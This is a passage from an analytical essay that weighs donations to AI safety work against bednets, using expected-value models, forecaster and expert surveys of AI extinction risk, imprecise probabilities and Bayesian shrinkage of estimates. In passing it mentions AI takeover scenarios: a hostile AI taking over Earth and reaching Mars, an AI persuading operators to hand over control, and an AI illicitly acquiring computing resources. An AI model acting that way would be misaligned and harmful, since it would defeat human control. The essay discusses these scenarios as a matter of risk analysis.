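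Thorstad's remaining objection is that the scenarios in the table use the number of people a place could support, but richer societies no longer have enough children to fill the space they have. Fertility was 1.1 children per woman in South Korea in 2022 and 1.8 in the United States, both too low to keep a population from shrinking. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The smallest scenario in the table has about 3,000 times as many.

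This projection assumes that a trend will continue for centuries, but an expected value must also include the chance that it reverses. Greaves and MacAskill noted that a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would make the expected number of future people 100 times higher than it would be with ten billion per century for a million years. Thorstad doubted that high-fertility groups or new technology would reverse the decline, but conceded that digital populations might expand much closer to the limit.

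Bostrom's arithmetic is fine if people who survive the present danger go on to face almost no risk. The disagreement is about whether later risk will be that low, so "mistake" is a strong word for most of this.

### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to fall. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, of which *v* comes from this century and 999*v* from later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by 0.2*f*, so the gain is 200*fv*, or 200 times the gain under constant risk.

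The result depends on how soon the danger ends and how safe the world is afterwards. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
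| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die before it ends, and a cut today achieves little.

Our species has survived for more than 200,000 years, from which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred that natural causes alone would leave it at least another 87,000. That implies a natural extinction risk of at most about 0.1% per century, and Ord puts it at one in 10,000. A later risk of 0.1% per century is therefore possible if people stop creating new dangers. There is no comparable record for risks from technology, because the worst of these are new or do not exist yet.

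In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examined three reasons to expect the human-made risk to fall. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single group. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make such a country's reason to prevent extinction at most twenty times stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, and it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety. The third reason is that people may settle other planets. This would protect against asteroids, but a hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars too.

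These are good objections, but they show only that nobody has proved the danger will end soon, and a donor doesn't need proof. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the temporary danger described above and 90% to constant risk gets 0.1 × 200*fv* + 0.9 × *fv*, or about 21*fv*. The donor would have to be well over 99% sure that the danger is not temporary to get back to roughly *fv*.

Thorstad also left out the argument that matters most for an AI safety charity, as too complicated for one paper. The argument is that if people build a very capable AI safely, it might manage the other risks, and they might never have to repeat the dangerous step. The evidence for this is no better than the evidence for the chance of an AI catastrophe, since both come from judgements about machines that nobody has built. With Greaves and MacAskill's ten microdooms per $1 billion and ten billion lives per century,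 $100 saves 0.05 lives if the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and 10 lives if it falls to 0.1% per century after this one. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives.

### Counting only the next few generations

Donors can avoid most of these questions by ignoring the distant future. In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested what she called the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk. She counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and nobody after that. She modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project, varying its chance of having any effect, its chance of backfiring, and how much it would reduce the risk if it succeeded.

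| Spending | Expected microdooms per $1 billion | Healthy years of life per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Least effective project | 20 | 13 |
| A project Duffy considered plausible | 160 | 188 |
| Best project she considered possible | 720 | 844 |
| Bednets (Against Malaria Foundation) | – | 19 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens, low weight on hens | – | 73 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens, Rethink Priorities' weights | – | 1,132 |

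A project has to avert about 150 microdooms per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bednets. Duffy thought that realistic projects ranged from slightly worse than bednets to about 40 times better. Even the most expensive of the earlier AI estimates, $300,000 per microdoom, is about 3,300 microdooms per $1 billion, more than four times the best result she considered possible. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is half her lowest. With the higher weights on hens, the cage-free campaigns are more cost-effective than every project she considered realistic.

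Duffy's results also depend on a donor's attitude to risk. If a project has a 45% chance of doing harm whenever it has any effect, a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference or making things worse may rank it below doing nothing. Projects that are likely to help are less affected by this aversion. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, rather than a wasted donation, has more reason to fund work to prevent extinction.

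### What governments pay to save a life

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US agencies set it at about $10 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this price to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a ten-year period, with a baseline risk of 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones calculated that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations count for nothing.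 Counting one future population the size of today's raises this to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varying inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's baseline answer doesn't fit his own value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but in the model it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person. The model appears to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in ten-year periods. In matching units, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero.

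However, the baseline also makes safety work very expensive. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so spending a year of it to remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk costs nearly $12 billion per microdoom. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is $100 million. At that price, removing a microdoom would save an expected 340 American lives, worth $3.4 billion to the US government, or 34 times the cost. Jones's argument shows that Americans should be willing to pay a lot for safety, but whether they can buy it at a reasonable price depends on an input Jones had to assume.

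In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They thought democratic governments could not base this spending on the value of all future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

A private donor can save lives more cheaply than a government protecting only its own citizens. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States should spend thousands of times more on AI safety than the whole world now does. A commenter replied that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than $10 million. The poster agreed, but thought Jones was addressing US policymakers, who value a life at the higher figure and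 count only Americans.

How much it is worth paying for AI safety work depends on who is paying. At $100 million per microdoom, the work costs about $290,000 per American life saved, well below what the US government is willing to pay. The cost falls to $12,500 per life when people in all countries are counted, but a donor could save more lives by spending the same money on bednets.

### If creating people has no value

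Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people alive at the time. The calculation then excludes the future populations in the first table. AI safety can still be more cost-effective than bednets, but only if it costs less than the earlier break-even price of about $40 million per microdoom.

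Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that the world could still be populated after an AI catastrophe. An AI that took power might create a vast population of digital minds, or a dictator might use AI to rule a large human population indefinitely. If a huge population will exist either way, AI safety work could make its lives better, and many people who see no value in creating extra lives would still value that. Others would not, because different individuals would exist under a dictator than would have existed otherwise, so no particular person would be better off. People with that stricter view would count only those alive today.

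## Objections that no meaningful number exists

The estimates so far all include the probability of an AI catastrophe and the amount by which a charity can change it, and nobody has measured either number. Some critics think such numbers are too unreliable to multiply. If the critics are right, the result is meaningless, so there is no point in correcting it.

### A catastrophe with no base rate

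An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that an AI catastrophe has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

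A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no comparable theory for AI, which leaves only judgement. When they read the reasons that forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control.

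Narayanan and Kapoor questioned the common practice of trusting forecasters because they have been right before. They argued that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecast that aliens will land next year, and that a track record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

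Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about such an event, about 1,000 would be enough, which is a lot but not impossible. The point about aliens is harder to answer, since somebody who is good at forecasting a thousand other rare events may still be bad at forecasting this one.

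Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about government policy. They thought a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an unexplained guess is not one. They didn't object to private decision makers, a group that includes donors, using forecasts. A donor doesn't have to justify a donation to the public but still wants the estimate to be right, so the complaint about reliability applies to charity even though the one about legitimacy doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader pointed out that nobody can be confident of this if the risk can't be estimated.

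*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* (2026), a post on Less Wrong, reached a similar conclusion even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value after accounting for the evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation informs the estimate. People who disagree about AI share no such theory. For example, Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid and a cult hoping for immortality reasons as Bostrom does.

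Another year without a catastrophe does little to settle whether AI will kill everyone, because it is about equally probable either way. Suppose one donor assigns a 10% probability to a theory on which AI will kill everyone, and another assigns it 0.1%. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the theory is true won't change either probability, however much of it they collect. Ten independent observations that are each twice as likely if the theory is true would move the donors to about 99% and 51%, and twenty would move both above 99.9%.

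The argument therefore depends on whether people can find evidence that distinguishes the theories. A reader of the post thought plenty already exists, because arguments about AI rely on checkable claims about algorithms, economics and politics. The author replied that the rival theories predict the same present, and that even new events may push their supporters in opposite directions. For instance, if an AI finds many unknown flaws in software, one side could take it as a warning and the other as good news for people who defend computers.

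The post assumes without showing that almost all evidence will be like this. Its own remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on how each would change its estimate if that happened. If they can, the probability is merely unsettled for now.

The post also raises a problem with definitions. Nobody can ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might still recover later. Forecasters can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about a checkable outcome, such as a given number of deaths by a given date.

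### What surveys and tournaments found

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) examined the answers of 1,321 AI researchers and put the same question to 241 language models. The table compares both groups with the participants in the tournament.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Near 0 to 1% (middle half) |
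| Domain experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% (middle half) |
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | 0 to 70% (middle 90%) |
| Language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% (middle 90%) |

The close agreement among the language models is not good evidence that 10% is right. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thought they were probably repeating an average of what people had written.

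The wording of a question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because of an inability to control AI. The median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. The general question includes the narrower outcome, so its probability cannot be lower, and at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what researchers would say after careful thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, which may explain some of the variation in their estimates.

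People who have studied the subject disagree too. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were domain experts. The experts' figures may be too high because worried people are more likely to enter the field or answer a survey about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 specialists, gives the same warning about its own respondents.

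The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, held in May and June, about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Although these are not estimates of extinction, they suggest that some of the disagreement about catastrophe is about how fast AI will improve, which people can check much sooner.

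### Whether a good record helps

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had progressed faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

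Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the extinction forecasts at all to prefer the superforecasters' numbers, because experts usually predict less well than trained forecasters. These results don't support that advice for AI, but they don't show that the experts were better overall either, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks.

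People have shown real skill at forecasting some AI developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with AI systems' actual scores. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while the forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that somebody who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. A donor can use such records to decide whom to believe about the next few years of AI progress, but they help very little in judging whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%.

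Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for rare events with no precedent. Hickman thought that stating them lets others see who is consistently right about AI progress. A more basic reply is that a donor who refuses to name a probability still has to give the money to someone.

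Take Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, and count only the 8 billion people now alive. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the spending saves

*p* × 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million × *p* lives

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion of bednets saves 200,000 lives. Spending the same amount on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation if *p* is 0.25%. A donor who accepts the other inputs and wants to save as many lives as possible, but buys bednets, is acting as if *p* is below 0.25%.

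This also makes the donor's task easier, because they don't have to choose between 3% and 10% when both are well above the threshold. But the superforecasters' median is only just above it, and many individual superforecasters' estimates are below it. The threshold also depends on the guess about what the spending achieves. If $1 billion prevents only 0.1% of catastrophes, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

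### When one number claims too much

Christian Smith worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Smith (2019) objected to treating every kind of uncertainty as a probability. Anyone can test whether a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an atheist who gives God a 2% chance of existing probably could not explain why the answer isn't 0.5% or 4%. Smith called numbers like the atheist's "hazy probabilities" and thought it was a mistake to put them in the same formula as the coin's 50%.

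Smith borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with one that looks simpler but can be solved only with something we don't have. Smith grew up among Christians who answered every question about how to live by telling people to follow the Bible. The Bible was clear about which god to worship, but not about whether to start a business. Similarly, donors can follow a rule to choose the highest expected value once they know the probabilities, but finding those probabilities is the hard part of the original problem.

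Smith extended this criticism to Bayesian adjustments, arguing that few donors have enough data to build a prior. Assuming all possibilities are equally likely doesn't solve the problem, Smith argued, since "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Karnofsky preferred to rely on an intuitive prior without writing it down. Smith agreed that intuitions deserve attention but thought that consulting them was ordinary good judgement, and that calling it Bayesian made it sound more mathematical than it was.

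Reducing an uncertain feeling to one number can also change a decision. Smith imagined guessing that the chance of a new technology was 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. But someone who gives the two guesses equal weight should use their average, about 1 in 200. This makes the expected value about five times higher, even though the person has no new information.

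Some philosophers would represent this kind of ignorance by a set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities. Suppose a donor thinks any probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 3% is reasonable and has no grounds for giving some more weight than others. The table uses the earlier assumptions about a $1 billion budget and adds another AI safety programme that prevents half as many catastrophes.

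| Probability of catastrophe | Lives saved by AI safety | By the less effective programme | By bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | 152,000 | 200,000 |
| 3% | 2,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 |

Bednets save more lives than the better AI programme at a probability of 0.1% and fewer at 3%. Neither is better at every probability in the set, so the donor cannot rank them. That does not mean the donor thinks they are equally good. If they were equal, a 10% cut in the price of bednets would make bednets the better choice, but here the donor still could not rank them. The donor can reject the less effective AI programme, because the better one saves twice as many lives at every probability. The maximality rule permits any option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the set, so it permits both bednets and the better AI programme.

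Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had argued that people must turn all their uncertainty into a probability before they can act. Smith replied that nobody has to use probabilities to decide. Smith is right that a choice does not reveal an exact number. If a donor accepts the other inputs, buying bednets suggests that they put the probability below 0.25%, but it doesn't show whether they put it at 0.1% or 0.001%. However, using a set of probabilities still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose its limits. No measurement supports a lower limit of 0.1% any more than a single estimate of 1%. If the donor had set the lower limit at 0.3%, AI safety would have been the better choice at every probability in the set.

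Choosing a small probability to be cautious doesn't solve this problem either. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad (2025), in part 10 of *Epistemics*, answered that we need evidence before assigning even a 1% probability to a specific claim about the distant future. There are countless such claims and many exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities. Thorstad's example was a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that a future in which extinction risk falls sharply is far more credible than Thorstad's example. Both points are sound, but if an estimate depends on three independent claims that each have a 1% chance of being true,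 the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Another response to a wide range is to try to narrow it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, called a probability fragile if more thought would probably change it. He expected that even an hour's work on some of these questions would change the best guess, though it would remove little of the uncertainty. He thought effective altruists had made a serious mistake by guessing at the most important considerations while carefully researching less important ones. For a donor who cannot rank bednets and AI safety, paying for better evidence may be worth more than choosing between them today.

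### When the work might do harm

All of these calculations treat safety work as helpful or, at worst, useless. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky thought accepting the Singularity Institute's arguments would increase the risk of catastrophe, because they encouraged people to build agents instead of tools, and he considered tools safer. He therefore thought withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating, given the funds it already had. He did not consider his case rigorous, partly because he found the Institute's arguments too vague to refute precisely.

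A reader of the 2026 career calculation raised the related worry that safety work makes AI easier to sell and so makes it arrive sooner. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay likewise noted that control is part of a good product, because customers want a system that does what they ask.

Even if safety research speeds up AI, it may not increase the total risk of extinction. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) sets out a simple model based on a 2008 conference survey. The median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over 85 years and assumes that a safe AI would end those dangers. If AI arrives one year earlier, the other risk falls by about 0.16 points (14 ÷ 85).

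If AI arrives earlier, there is also less time to prepare. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds an average of 0.125 percentage points to that risk. On these numbers, speeding up AI slightly reduces the total risk. But if AI accounts for 14 points of the total and everything else for 5, speeding up AI by a year removes only 0.06 points of other risk and adds 0.35 points of risk from AI. GiveWell concluded that the overall effect was unclear and depended heavily on inputs that are very hard to estimate.

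Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. Every action has consequences nobody can foresee, and these may be far larger than the intended ones. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gave the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds and then delays others they meet, which can change which children those people conceive. The children's actions will have effects for thousands of years. James Lenman had argued in 2000 that such unforeseeable effects make it hard to see how consequences could guide what we do.

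These effects don't actually cancel out. If an action has 10,000 further effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, they typically leave a total of about 80 units either way. But nobody has reason to expect a positive total rather than a negative one, so Greaves argued that the unforeseen effects add nothing to the *expected* difference between helping and not helping. Lenman rejected this reasoning because it relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever the evidence favours neither, and that principle can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is one colour, you might give red a probability of a half (red or not red) or a tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves thought this problem did not undermine the principle in cases like the old lady's.

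Greaves worried more about what she called complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect large benefits, other reasons to expect large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety research fits this description, since it may prevent a catastrophe or bring one closer. Bednets fit it too, because their long-run effects depend partly on whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the distant future, and Lewis was unsure whether it is.

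Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019) applies sets of probabilities and the maximality rule to this problem, and concludes that many of the rankings effective altruists use are hard to defend. Mogensen argued that a donor who reasons this way could not even rank the Against Malaria Foundation above Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to ill children. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* defends the simpler approach of assigning probabilities to the consequences and calculating the expected value. Greaves allowed that this kind of answer might ultimately be correct.

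Cluelessness about the distant future is therefore not a reason to prefer bednets to AI safety. A donor who counts only the next few generations, as Duffy did, can ignore most of it when evaluating bednets, but less of it when evaluating AI safety, because research that hastens a catastrophe could do harm within a few decades.

Carl Shulman suggested a way to include harm in the estimate, in his feedback on Kaas's post. Kaas agreed that the post's argument did not address whether an existential-risk charity helps or does harm. Shulman's model multiplies two uncertain quantities. One is the direction of the charity's effect, which follows a bell curve centred on zero or with a substantial part below it. The other is the scale of the effect, which is always positive and has a thick tail, so very large values are not especially rare. If the two are independent, then

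expected effect = average direction × average scale

If the average direction is zero, the expected effect is zero at any scale. A thick tail makes both the possible benefits and the possible harms enormous.

The simplest version has only two directions, help and harm, of equal size. Suppose a career in AI safety changes the risk by 10 microdooms and costs $3 million, as in one of the earlier estimates. With a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it, the expected reduction is

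0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 microdoom

This is a tenth of the original estimate, so the cost per microdoom rises from $300,000 to $3 million.

| Chance of help / harm | Expected microdooms averted | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 10 | $300,000 |
| 90% / 10% | 8 | $375,000 |
| 55% / 45% | 1 | $3 million |
| 51% / 49% | 0.2 | $15 million |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | – |
| 45% / 55% | −1 | – |

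The break-even price with bednets was about $40 million per microdoom for a donor who counts only people now alive. This career stays below that price even with a 51% chance of helping. Doubt about whether the work helps or harms therefore makes a very large estimate uncompetitive only if the chances are almost exactly even or harm is more likely. But lowering the chance of helping from 55% to 45%, which would be a minor disagreement in most of these debates, turns a good donation into a harmful one.

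With Shulman's bell curve, a 55% chance of helping reduces the estimate to about a sixth of its original size, compared with a tenth in the two-outcome version. The reduction is smaller because the whole curve lies slightly towards the helpful side, so the benefits are also larger on average than the harms. If the harms are twice as large as the benefits in the two-outcome version, the same 55% chance gives 5.5 − 9, an expected increase in risk of 3.5 microdooms.

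The size of a project's effect may also be related to whether it helps or harms, because the research with the largest effects may be the research that most advances AI itself. Suppose a project is equally likely to have an effect of 1 microdoom or 100, with a 60% chance of helping if the effect is small and a 48% chance if it is large. The project is 54% likely to help, but its expected effect is to raise the risk by 1.9 microdooms, because a large effect is slightly more likely to harm than to help.

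## How a prior over charities shrinks a large estimate

A donor who accepts a rough estimate for an AI safety charity, and thinks the charity is more likely to help than to harm, still has to decide how much to trust the estimate. Karnofsky argued in 2011, starting with examples about restaurants and beer, that such estimates are usually much too high, even if the person making them is as likely to guess too low as too high.

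### Reviews of a beer

Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. In his first GiveWell post, Karnofsky explained why with a formula from BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by its users' reviews:

rating = (*v* × *R* + *m* × *C*) ÷ (*v* + *m*)

Here *v* is the number of reviews a beer has, *R* is their average, and *C* is the average for all beers on the site, which was 3.66. The site set *m* to 10, which has the same effect as giving every beer ten extra reviews of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

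The result depends on *m*. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a higher value, and that little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it. He couldn't see how anyone would justify 10 rather than 1 or 100. In principle the choice can be justified, because *m* should be the variance of the reviews of a single beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers (variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). Ten is right if the standard deviation of a beer's reviews is about three times the standard deviation in quality between beers. A site with millions of reviews can estimate both variances, but donors have no such data on charities. Karnofsky pointed out that it isn't even clear which population of charities or actions they should average over.

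### The formula for charities

A cost-effectiveness estimate has no count of reviews attached, so Karnofsky used the size of the estimate error instead. He assumed that the prior over charities and the estimate error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and Amodei worked out what follows. If the prior has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the estimate is *x* with an error of standard deviation *s*, then

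posterior mean = (*μ*/*σ*² + *x*/*s*²) ÷ (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Doubling the estimate's standard error cuts its weight to a quarter. The posterior variance is 1 ÷ (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²), which is smaller than the variance of either the prior or the estimate.

Karnofsky used a scale on which an average charity scores 0 and a charity one standard deviation better, in the top 16%, scores 1. He then took an estimate of 10 and varied its error.

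| Error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 8.0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

With an error of 10, the donor ends up believing almost exactly what they believed before, because nearly all estimates of 10 are overestimates. The error is equally likely to go either way, but there are a great many charities near 0 that a large error could raise to 10, and practically none at 20 that it could lower to 10.

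Karnofsky was arguing with Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, who had said that uncertainty should count against a charity only if it is lopsided or the donor dislikes risk. Crouch had also argued for recommending Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms, without investigating the quarter of its budget spent on advocacy and other work. If all of that money were wasted, the published cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent. That calculation allows generously for waste but not for error in the $3.40 estimate itself.

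Yudkowsky objected to the charts when the GiveWell post appeared on Less Wrong, saying that the prior and the estimate in the first one could not both be right. If charities vary with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates have an error of 1, the estimates will vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4. An estimate of 10 is seven times that, and would occur about once in a trillion estimates. Somebody who sees one should suspect a mistake in the prior or in the stated error rather than settle on 5. He is right about that case. But if the error is 10, estimates vary with a standard deviation of about 10, and an estimate of 10 is not unusual. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the last row of the table, which most resembles an estimate for an AI safety charity.

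### When bolder claims are rougher

Karnofsky then let the error grow with the claim. Suppose somebody estimates that an action is worth *X*, but so roughly that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2*X*. The error is then *X* as well. With the same prior as before, the weight on the estimate is 1/(*X*² + 1), so

posterior mean = *X*/(*X*² + 1)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. Above 1, larger estimates shrink to smaller values. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense and offered it as an answer to Pascal's mugging.

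Karnofsky also used the formula to criticize donors who try to be cautious by multiplying a huge estimate by 1% or 10%. A donor who thinks an estimate of *X* has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values the action at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* grows. If the estimate is a million, the donor values the action at 100, while the formula gives a millionth. Karnofsky objected that these donors choose the discount without considering how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior.

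The posterior mean declines only because the error is assumed to grow in proportion to the estimate. If the error stays fixed, the posterior mean always rises with the estimate. Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested *X*/2 or the square root of *X*. Halving the error only moves the peak from an estimate of 1 to an estimate of 2. With the square root, the posterior mean becomes *X*/(*X* + 1), which levels off just below 1 and never falls. Karnofsky replied that the error had to be proportional to the estimate to keep a constant 16% chance that the right estimate is average or worse. That is reasonable for back-of-the-envelope guesses. Under the square-root rule, an estimate of 100 has an error of only 10, so a large enough claim would make the donor practically certain that a charity is above average.

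Another commenter, Ron Noble, found the result absurd because it means that the more promising a charity looks, the more likely it is to be the worst in the world. Karnofsky answered that the problem disappears if one measures charities by orders of magnitude. He said the curve was close to how he reacted to such numbers. If he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

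A weaker assumption gives a similar result. In the forum discussion of Christian Smith's essay, *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, a commenter cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu about cases where extreme performance is a sign of unreliability, and worried that this might apply when effective altruists compare AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor. Suppose that half of all estimates are careful, with an error of 0.5, and half are wild, with an error of 10, and that the donor can't tell them apart. An estimate of 1 is probably careful, but an estimate of 5 is almost certainly wild, because careful analysts hardly ever get such a result. The posterior mean is about 0.7 for an estimate of 1, 1.0 for an estimate of 2, 0.5 for 3 and 0.05 for 5. Beyond that it rises again, but only to 0.1 for an estimate of 10.

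### Several independent estimates

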